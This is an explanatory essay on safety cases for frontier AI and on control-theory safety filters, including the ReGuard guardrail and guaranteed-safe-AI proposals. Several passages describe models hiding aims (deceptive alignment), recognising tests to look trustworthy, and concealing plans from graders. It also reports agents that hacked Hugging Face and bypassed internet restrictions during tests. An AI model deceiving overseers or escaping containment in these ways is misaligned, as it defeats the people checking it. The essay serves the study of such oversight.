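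The top claim might be that the software is acceptably safe for helping nurses decide which patients to send to hospital. The context would limit this claim to adults X-rayed on the unit's own machine at weekends, with a radiologist checking every image on Monday. Three smaller claims would support it: the software finds at least 95 of every 100 fractures, nurses still send on a patient whose wrist looks broken when the software finds nothing, and the radiologist catches most of the fractures that the nurses and software miss. As evidence, the unit could offer a test on 2,000 of its old X-rays, observations of nurses at work and the radiologist's records.

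In the argument, the unit explains why all this is enough. A score of 95 per cent means little if most of the fractures in the test were obvious, so the unit has to explain how it chose the X-rays, and also why a patient can safely wait until Monday. Readers can then challenge a particular step. A doctor might point out that the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, often looks intact on the first X-ray even when it is broken. The software and the radiologist could both miss that fracture for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure.

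The unit also has to keep the case up to date. If the hospital stops paying for the Monday check, the top claim loses much of its support, even though the software is the same.

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims appear as goals, reasoning steps as strategies, and evidence as "solutions" that refer to data or results. Special marks show where a goal still needs work. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

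Large safety cases can be modular. The software's supplier could write one module about the X-ray reader, and the unit could write another about its nurses and patients. The unit's module would rely on claims in the supplier's, so the unit would have to review its own argument whenever the supplier changed the software. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York, extends this approach to AI of every kind. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The paper proposes a single case covering the model, the system built around it and the ethics of using it. The injuries unit might then have to ask both how many fractures are missed and who suffers most from them.

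### Four reasons to trust a model

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the safety case to frontier AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They presented it as a method that six British industries already used, and described four kinds of argument a developer could make. A water company, for example, might want an AI agent to run its pumping stations, where the worst outcome would be untreated water reaching people's taps.

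In an inability argument, developers claim that the agent could not cause the harm even if it tried, because it lacks the skill. The evidence would come from tests in which experts try their best to elicit the harmful behaviour. In a control argument, developers accept that the agent might have the skill but claim that the measures around it would prevent the harm. For example, the agent may be unable to open a certain valve because an engineer has to turn it by hand.

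In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the agent could let the untreated water through but argues that it won't. This is harder to support, because the developer has to show that the agent will behave as well in real use as it does when people are checking. A deference argument is for systems so advanced that people can no longer judge them. The developer would rely on the judgement of another AI system that has already proved to be a credible adviser.

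Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improve. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack this year may be able to next year, and its developer will then need another reason to call it safe. Of the other arguments, control depends on the safeguards not failing together. Trustworthiness arguments can be wrong if a model recognises tests, because it can then make itself look more trustworthy than it is. Deference requires people to have judged the AI adviser correctly.

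In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) presented safety cases as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They acknowledged that it was still largely unclear what such a case would look like for frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases one of its research programmes the same year. Its researchers and their collaborators have since written templates and sketches, including one on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks and another on control. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, contributed to a paper on scheming, and Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. None of the work in this area listed in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* had gone through formal peer review.

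Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. DeepMind's 2024 framework had four levels of protection for deployed models, and the third relied on a safety case. McDermid and colleagues noticed that its description implied goals, ways of dividing them up and evidence, though it did not use the engineers' terms. DeepMind's process has since moved closer to engineering practice, judging by *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on how companies publish their safety policies. The process now includes assessing risk before and after safeguards and deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

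### What the York critics think is missing

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, all at York, aims to correct AI researchers' work on safety cases. It points out that these researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, which is relevant only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind it. Otherwise, developers are just presenting evidence at the time of release, and the paper says they should describe it that way.

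Their main complaint is about timing. Engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use, whereas Clymer and colleagues concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model. Aircraft passengers are safe mainly because engineers made careful choices long before they tested how the engines cope with birds. AI developers make comparable choices when they decide which texts to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model that reasons in a form nobody can read. A safety case started after training comes too late to influence either decision.

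*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) does discuss earlier stages and mentions a separate safety case for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Feakins and colleagues object that dividing the case this way hides how a decision at one stage affects the others. They also criticise the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think a company needs a good safety culture even more when its models are powerful and hard to understand.

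They also find that AI researchers say too little about which hazards belong in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer would still have to look for smaller harms somewhere, such as those a model can cause by flattering its users. This is true even if, as an AI safety researcher could argue, every analysis needs a limit and somebody else can write a case about smaller harms.

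Some of the cases also lack arguments. The cyberattack template goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack to the evidence, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. In the wrist example, this would be like citing the 95 per cent score in support of the top claim without explaining how the unit chose its X-rays.

Finally, the York researchers oppose a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety cases into hard standards over time, because operators value safety cases for their flexibility. This objection is weaker than the others because the York researchers also want industry standards for particular AI hazards, similar to the integrity levels that carmakers use. Clymer and colleagues could reply that they want much the same.

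### A case about deception and weapons

Feakins and colleagues outline their alternative as a safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this, they examine two hazardous events from AI researchers' own sketches. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want only because it is hiding different aims. The other is a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they ask for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every control.

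In their discussion of weapons, one control leads to the next. A model learns about dangerous science from its pretraining data, which are too extensive for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer therefore trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining danger. Training on people's judgements can also make a model more flattering, and the risk owner has to decide about that too. If the developer wrote the case only from the final test results, this exchange of one risk for another might go unnoticed.

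The evidence cited on deception is training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that made a model act covertly less often. The model may have recognised some of the tests, so this evidence needs a caveat. Engineers could put it in the statement of confidence that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) lets them attach to a claim.

The outline answers the complaint about timing but does less to address the one about hazard analysis. Both of its hazardous events come from the AI researchers whom the York authors criticise for thin hazard analysis, and it does not use a method such as STPA to look for others. Its top goal, that the system will never contribute to a catastrophe, is also stricter than the usual claim of acceptable safety. Even a covert action rate well below 1 per cent could not show that this goal is met. The York authors present the outline as a basic illustration and plan to develop it.

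Extinction is especially hard to handle with a method based on acceptable risk. The York researchers note that its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would make the total risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP helps, since it lets a risk owner stop when the cost of further protection would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But simple arithmetic suggests that ALARP would seldom let a developer stop.

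Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the safeguard saves an average of

1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05 lives a year,

at a cost of £200 million per life. A factory owner could reasonably call that grossly disproportionate. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the same safeguard saves an average of 400,000 lives a year, at £25 per life. A developer that took this possibility seriously would have to keep adding safeguards long after a factory owner could stop, or decide not to build the system. It would also have to estimate the probabilities, for which it has very little evidence.

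### Why AI researchers do it differently

AI researchers have reasons to concentrate on the finished model. Engineers can calculate how a turbine blade's thickness affects its strength, but nobody can predict from a training plan what a new model will be able to do. Tests after training may therefore be the best evidence available. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect mathematical proof to be difficult for general-purpose models, and they acknowledge that frontier AI has no established standards from which engineers could derive detailed requirements. Clymer and colleagues also said that developers could adapt the paper's framework to decide whether to continue training.

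This defence works best for inability arguments. If a model really cannot plan a cyberattack, it doesn't matter much how its developer trained it. The defence works less well for arguments that a model is trustworthy. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model might stop cheating, or it might only stop mentioning it, and tests of the finished model could give the same results either way. A record of the training would help people judge which is more likely. The York criticism about timing is therefore strongest where a developer asks people to trust a capable model.

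Models can also do harm before release. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on internet access and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. A safety case that applied only to release would not have covered either incident.

### Paper safety

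Safety engineers also know that an established safety case can fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had not checked their work properly. He warned against "paper safety", in which people produce documents that confirm what they already believe.

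Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a similar worry about AI companies. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's thinking worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. As a release date approaches, a team that has to argue that its model is safe may look harder for reassuring evidence than for bad news.

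Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt has found a fault in the AI version of the method and joined an old debate among safety engineers. But the Nimrod's safety case came from an experienced industry with its own standards and advisers, so adopting the traditional method would not by itself remove the problem.

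Proposals for "risk cases" have caused some confusion. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators review a risk case alongside the safety case, as a court hears both sides. The *International AI Safety Report* repeated this advice. Researchers at York object that the Ministry of Defence and others had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

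However, the two proposals share little except the name. Haddon-Cave wanted the same people to write the same document with a different attitude, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted an opposing argument. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence on whether an opposing argument would help. Requiring one might well reduce Greenblatt's worry, because somebody would have the job of finding bad news.

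Anthropic has moved towards the kind of document that Greenblatt prefers. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports are meant to describe the overall risk candidly, including how a model might cause harm, the evidence, the safeguards and a review of past decisions. Regular reports partly answer the complaint that developers write safety cases once and forget them. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

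### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the safety case to an earlier stage. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes aviation's standard of rigour hard to reach.

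OpenAI's guidelines cover the training, containment and monitoring of models. Under these, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should limit how often it can recognise that it is being tested before they stop and investigate. The programs that grade a model should not see its reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its plans. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also describes tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and an alarm that alerts an employee and can pause the run.

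Under other guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The leaders of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alarm in time, the run would stop automatically. OpenAI also wants staff to record dissent in "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. These would give critics a formal place in the process, much as an opposing risk case would.

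These proposals partly meet the York researchers' demand for safety cases that begin during development. They cover training decisions, make particular managers responsible for the risk and require an investigation after an incident. But the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, went further. The company said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and then to public release.

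The November post also outlines an argument. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's aims, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a shift from control towards trustworthiness. Before relaxing the controls, OpenAI would need to show that the evidence for trustworthiness is strong enough.

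The guidelines do not settle how developers should find hazards or show that their safeguards are sufficient. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls them a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a list of risks may leave out the one that matters. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Airlines likewise report near misses because the next one may end in a crash.

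Outside reviewers will be able to examine part of this work. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards, and said that their work would complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, describes what each will do. Transluce, which will study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, will receive safety case documentation. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, by checking four claims:

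1. Training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's employees were using them.
4. If a model did plan it, people could detect the reasoning.

A safety case should make clear how these claims depend on each other. A lack of recorded attempts is reassuring only if the company could have detected them, so the third claim needs support from the fourth. Good test results are stronger evidence if training gave the model no reason to hide its behaviour, so the second claim depends partly on the first. Because the claims cover training, testing and use, they come closer to the York idea of a safety case than a test just before release does.

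The assessors have limited time and access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information from these reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it does not want outsiders to see. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. McDermid and colleagues explain that many older industries require the people who check a safety case to be more independent of the developer when the possible harm is greater.

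## What can control theory guarantee, and for which AI systems?

Control theorists can sometimes prove, before a machine runs, that it will never enter a dangerous state. Tests can only put an upper limit on how often it does. But a proof needs equations for how the machine and its surroundings behave. Engineers have good equations for a braking car, but nobody has them for a chatbot and the person typing to it, so researchers are trying to find out how much of the theory still applies to chatbots.

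### States, inputs and feedback

The state of a system is the list of numbers someone needs in order to predict what it will do next. For a car on a straight road, these might be its position and speed. The input is whatever the controller can choose, such as how hard to brake. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, usually written as

ẋ = f(x, u),

where x is the state, u is the input and the dot means "rate of change". In a tutorial, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a car on a race track whose state has five numbers: two for its position, and one each for its heading, speed and rate of turning.

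A cruise control uses feedback, unlike an accelerator held in one position, because it measures the car's speed and adds power on a hill. A system is stable if it stays close to the desired state after a small disturbance. A cruise control is unstable if it overcorrects and the car swings between 90 and 130 km/h.

A stable system can still be unsafe, as when a car holds a steady speed until it hits a wall. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) treats stability and safety as separate requirements. It starts with a mechanism that keeps a system within its limits, adds guarantees that the system will also settle down, and demonstrates this on a driver-assistance system. Some AI researchers use "stability" differently. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that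 in research on causality it mainly means that a model still works when its data change.

### When it is too late to brake

The failure set contains the states that a system must never enter, such as a car touching an obstacle. The safe set contains the states from which some choice of inputs can avoid failure forever. A car that has not yet hit an obstacle but can no longer avoid hitting it is in neither set.

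Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, and can brake at *a* = 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/2a = 30²/12 = 75 metres.

If there is an obstacle 80 metres ahead, the car is still safe, because it can stop with 5 metres to spare. If the driver coasts for half a second, the car covers 15 metres and has 65 left. A crash is then unavoidable, and even with full braking the car will hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

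The safety value function expresses this as a number:

V(x) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(x(t))).

Here ℓ is the distance to failure, which is negative inside the failure set, and a policy is a rule for choosing inputs. Engineers find the closest the car comes to the obstacle under each policy, then choose the policy that makes this distance largest. At 80 metres the best policy is to brake fully, so V is 5 metres. At 65 metres V is −10, because the car needs 10 more metres of road than it has. The safe set is every state where V is at least zero.

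Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way of calculating V. If time passes in steps, V satisfies the equation

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state)}.

A state's value is therefore the smaller of its present distance to failure and the value of the best state the car can reach next. A computer can set V equal to ℓ everywhere, then apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states where V is not negative approximate the largest possible safe set, because every policy fails from a state where V is negative.

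The difficulty is the number of states. If a computer considers 100 values for each number in the state, it must consider 10,000 states for a car described by its position and speed, and 10 billion for the race car, whose state has five numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend this method for systems with few state variables and known equations.

### Barrier functions

Engineers can avoid much of this calculation if they can write down a formula for a safe set. For the braking car, a suitable formula is

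h = d − v²/2a,

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. This is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. The car is safe as long as h does not fall below zero, and engineers can ensure this by requiring that

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here α is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It implies that h is always at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A function used this way is called a control barrier function. Engineers only have to check that some available input satisfies the condition in each safe state, rather than consider every journey the car might make.

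If the car brakes at a rate *b*, the distance shrinks at v metres per second while the speed falls at *b*. The rate of change of h is then

ḣ = −v + vb/a.

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

At 80 metres h is 5, so with α = 1 per second the car has to brake at

6 × (1 − 5/30) = 5 m/s² or more.

That is five-sixths of full braking. At 105 metres, h is 30 and the formula gives zero, so the car may hold its speed but must not accelerate. At 75 metres it has to brake fully. A larger α would let the car hold its speed for longer, but it would then have to brake more sharply. For example, with α = 6 per second, it could still hold its speed at 80 metres.

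The braking required by the formula never exceeds 6 m/s² while h is positive, so the brakes can always supply it. Other machines can't always supply the input they need, and Wang and colleagues warn that limits on the inputs make barrier functions harder to design.

### What the proof assumes

The proof applies only if the car can brake as hard as the formula assumes. On a wet road the car might decelerate at 4 m/s² instead of 6, and its stopping distance would be 112.5 metres. At 80 metres, the car would still count as safe under the formula, but it would crash.

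Engineers usually deal with this by assuming the worst. If they calculate with 4 m/s², the guarantee also holds on a dry road, but the car keeps a longer distance than it needs there. They can also assume that other road users will do the most dangerous thing the engineers consider possible. The more they allow for, the more slowly or farther from others the car has to drive, and if it had to allow for any pedestrian jumping into the road, it could hardly drive through a town.

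Engineers can measure a reasonable worst case for brakes, tyres and even pedestrians. This is much harder when a system's output is advice, because the worst case then depends on what someone does with it.

### Safety filters and Simplex

A car controlled only for safety would stay parked, so engineers use one controller for the task and add a safety filter that overrides it when necessary. The filter has a fallback policy, such as full braking, and a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the controller's next action. If so, a switching rule allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

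Suppose the filter checks the car every half second. At 95 metres the driving software proposes to coast, which would leave 80 metres. The car could still stop from there, so the filter allows it. At 80 metres the software proposes to coast again. That would leave 65 metres, too short a distance to stop in, so the filter applies the brakes and the car stops 5 metres from the obstacle.

The guarantee is the same whether a distracted driver or a neural network that nobody understands proposed to coast. The idea is attractive for AI because the filter can work with any controller, as long as the car starts in a safe state and the monitor's predictions are right.

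Wang and colleagues compare two ways of intervening. A filter that switches only at the last moment leaves the controller the most freedom, but the car may jerk if the controller keeps driving towards the limit. A filter with a barrier function chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed, so its corrections are smoother.

A filter also restricts the controller more when its fallback is weaker. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², the car needs 150 metres to stop, so the filter has to intervene much earlier to keep the car safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the states in which each filter leaves the controller's commands unchanged.

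Engineers used the same arrangement long before the present interest in AI. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple, thoroughly verified one. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the region from which that controller can recover. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated normal controller and a backup that uses the control laws of the older 747.

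Hobbs and Feron (2021) call this family of methods "run time assurance" in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Hobbs had worked on automatic collision avoidance for the US Air Force, whose F-16 fighters have a filter that can override the pilot. If a pilot loses consciousness and the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

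All these designs need a dependable fallback. Pulling up is a good one for an aircraft, and the 747's control laws had been used in flight for decades. Nobody has a simple, verified program that can take over a conversation from a chatbot, for example when a user is discussing their divorce.

### Treating a conversation as a dynamical system

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, nevertheless proposed extending safety filters to conversations. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave. The instruction does no immediate harm, but the child may choose a metal bowl. Like the driver who coasts at 80 metres, the chatbot has done something that may lead to an accident it can no longer prevent. A filter would change the instruction beforehand to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

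The state in this model includes the outside world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal representation of the conversation. The system can directly access only its internal representation, so the filter has to work with that. The chatbot's sentences and the user's replies and actions change the state, much as steering and braking change a car's state.

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish people's needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, from their values. They treat needs as constraints that the system must always respect, and values as objectives that it should pursue as well as it can. For example, a chatbot recommending a recipe may trade speed against taste, but it must not risk causing a kitchen fire to improve either.

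Someone has to tell the system what people need. Designers can write rules that apply to everybody, and users can mention individual needs such as a nut allergy. Bajcsy and Fisac also hope that a model can identify common-sense dangers and infer some personal needs from a user's behaviour. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explained how to make popcorn in a covered bowl, and its output included a warning that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They describe such examples as anecdotal.

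They then define safety as a game. The AI system chooses the policy that keeps the conversation as far from failure as possible, while an imaginary opponent chooses the most dangerous thing the user could plausibly do. Designers decide what counts as plausible, as they do when they set a car's operational design domain. The chatbot can hardly mention a kitchen knife if designers assume that a user might do anything, and it may not warn the child about metal bowls if they assume that users are always sensible.

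Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filter in this game will keep a conversation out of the failure set, whatever the underlying chatbot proposes, if the conversation starts in a state that the monitor considers safe and the user behaves within the assumed limits. The proof requires the monitor to predict correctly whether the fallback will work. It also uses the failure set that the AI system infers, so the theorem still holds if a remark hurts a user and the chatbot doesn't notice.

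They acknowledge that a chatbot may miss such harm. Because the filter's parts would be learned from data, they expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and these leave room for rare disasters. They also worry that people could misuse the method, since a system that predicts users' reactions over many turns could manipulate those users. They expect filters to improve as models do. That may be true on average, but a filter built from the same model as the chatbot could share its blind spots.

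### A guardrail that learns to recover

Bajcsy and Fisac later helped to build and test a filter of this kind, called ReGuard. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) criticised guardrails that can only refuse. If an AI agent is steering a car towards a wall, blocking its next command does not stop the car, so ReGuard also has to find a command that avoids the crash.

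ReGuard is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, trained further on the consequences of its choices. During this training, the model received its distance from failure instead of the usual reinforcement learning rewards, and it learned to estimate the safety value function from written descriptions of the situation. ReGuard was tested in three simulated settings.

In the first, the model steered a car past two round obstacles without leaving the road. The car moved at constant speed, so the model could only steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers also trained an ideal filter that received the car's exact position instead of a description.

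| Driving by itself | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the ideal filter using only text. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, because ReGuard had trained for 66 hours on this task, while GPT-5 had no such training and the researchers set it to reason as little as possible before answering. OpenAI has since released stronger models. A driver that crashes or leaves the road in nearly a fifth of its runs is not safe by any engineering standard, and Pandya and colleagues stress that they do not want language models to drive cars.

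These figures are for ReGuard driving alone. The researchers also used it as a filter for three other language models, and it produced the highest success rate with all three. A guardrail that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the car could crash. It did not help more cars reach the goal.

Adding a recovery policy to that guardrail hardly helped either. The guardrail's monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash, so it tended to raise the alarm too late for recovery. ReGuard did better because its monitor and fallback were trained together.

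However, ReGuard's own monitor often let unsafe actions through, which is a worse mistake for a safety filter than blocking safe ones. It correctly identified 99 per cent of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but only 56 per cent of those from which it could not. It let the other 44 per cent through because it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

In the second setting, an agent had to bring a shopping basket below $50 before checkout, and had time to remove only a few items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. With only eight baskets, a difference of two could easily be luck.

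In the third setting, the AI gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should turn, and it had to put this into words that the driver would follow. When it stepped in only at dangerous moments, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a stubborn driver, who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. ReGuard learned to describe the danger and put its advice in capitals. This is some evidence that a filter can work through another person's decisions, though a real driver might react differently to such forceful advice.

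### What a learned filter can promise

The classical guarantee depends on the value function satisfying its equation exactly in every state. A learned value function satisfies it only approximately, in situations like those from its training, so it loses the guarantee. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

Engineers could restore a guarantee if they knew the learned function's maximum error. If the error never exceeded 10 metres, the filter could intervene whenever the estimate fell below 10 metres, and the true value would always be at least zero. Nobody knows such a limit for a neural network that reads text, so an estimate of 5 metres might be right, or a crash might already be unavoidable.

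The remaining guarantees are statistical. Pandya and colleagues mention conformal prediction, which uses a sample of test cases to limit how often a model's estimates will be wrong. This is useful if later cases resemble the sample, but they may not if an attacker, or a capable agent trying to finish its task, searches for situations in which the filter overestimates safety.

The method also needs a simulator that reliably predicts what happens after each action. A programmer can simulate a shopping basket in an afternoon, but simulating what a worried patient will do in the month after reading a chatbot's answer is far harder.

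### Should alignment become a branch of control theory?

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues for a much larger role for control theory. According to the paper, most alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and researchers rarely examine how their methods affect each other.

Perrier answers the second complaint with a list of ten layers at which people can measure and control AI, from computer chips through training and model behaviour to law and society. Someone who proposes a safeguard should say which layer it acts on and what it changes elsewhere. For example, a badly designed supply of training data could undermine a filter on the finished model's answers. STPA diagrams also connect technical and organisational controls, but Perrier wants to describe the connections with equations.

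A small example shows how this might work. Let w be the model's weights and u the change that the developer makes to them at each step of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise.

Let y be a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how offensive its answers are, and suppose that

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + noise.

Here c is a known list of numbers for how much each weight contributes. With these equations, standard methods can estimate the weights from the behaviour and calculate the best correction. A real language model has no such list, because how offensive an answer is depends on the question and on billions of weights acting together in ways that nobody can write as a simple sum. Perrier presents the example as a toy, and it shows what control theory could do if someone first found the equations for a real model.

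Perrier answers several objections to applying control theory to AI. One is that AI is too complex. Perrier replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems, including some that repeatedly plan a short way ahead. Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that this affects every method that optimises something, and that robust control can allow for errors in the objective.

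The second reply is weaker than it looks because robust control requires a known limit on how large the errors can be. An engineer can measure brakes and find that they provide between 4 and 6 m/s² of deceleration. Nobody can give a similar range for the gap between a model's score for honesty and its actual honesty, especially if training rewards the model for raising the score.

Ullrich and colleagues are also optimistic about combining the fields, but explain why the methods do not transfer directly. Control theorists usually start from explicit equations, while the knowledge in a learned model is implicit. Many AI systems also turn an input into an output, so questions about how a state develops over time do not arise in the usual way. Safeguards that hand control to a conventional system at a set threshold transfer more easily, but they limit what the AI can do.

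### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and other AI safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a more ambitious proposal. They want to pair an AI system with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

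The braking car has all of these. Its world model is the equations for speed and distance, its specification is that the car must never touch the obstacle, and the barrier condition provides the proof. The proposal would extend this approach to much more powerful systems.

Critics doubt that anyone could write the world model. Proving that a new medicine designed by an AI system is harmless would require a model that predicts what the molecule does in every patient's body. The specification is difficult too, because someone would have to define harm mathematically before "do not harm anyone" could be proved. And a proof based on a wrong model may be worthless, as it was for the car on the wet road.

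Supporters reply that the world model can contain ranges and probabilities, and the proof can then put an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of ruling it out. The verifier could check each plan the system proposes without analyzing the whole neural network. The system could supply the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Developers could also begin with narrow uses, such as balancing an electricity grid.

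This reply is persuasive for electricity grids, where engineers already know the physics, but less so for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend mostly on people. Errors in the world model may also be more dangerous when the system is very capable, because a system that searches millions of plans for one that passes the check may find one that passes only because the model is wrong.

Perrier thinks methods that aim for a high probability of safety may be more practical for language models than absolute guarantees. Bajcsy and Fisac would prefer absolute guarantees but do not expect them soon. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI who accept probabilistic guarantees are therefore close to both views. They still disagree about whether anyone can build a world model good enough to make those probabilities meaningful.

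### Three meanings of "control"

When a control theorist calls a system controllable, she is using a definition that Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. For a linear system with n state variables, ẋ = Ax + Bu, this is true exactly when

rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n.

The matrix B shows what the input changes directly, AB shows what it changes through one intermediate step, and so on. The rank counts how many independent directions this gives. A toy car with a remote control has two state variables, position and speed. The control changes the speed directly and the position through the speed, so the rank is 2 and the car is controllable. If two identical toy cars respond to the same remote control, there are four state variables but the rank is still 2, so a child can drive both cars across the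 room but cannot use the control to close the gap between them.

Meeting Kalman's condition does not show that a system is safe. The condition leaves out limits on the inputs, so a car counts as controllable even when it is too close to a wall to stop. Meeting the condition is also little evidence of alignment. In Perrier's toy example, the system meets it easily because the developer can change every weight directly, but it is hard for the developer to know which weights would make the model behave well.

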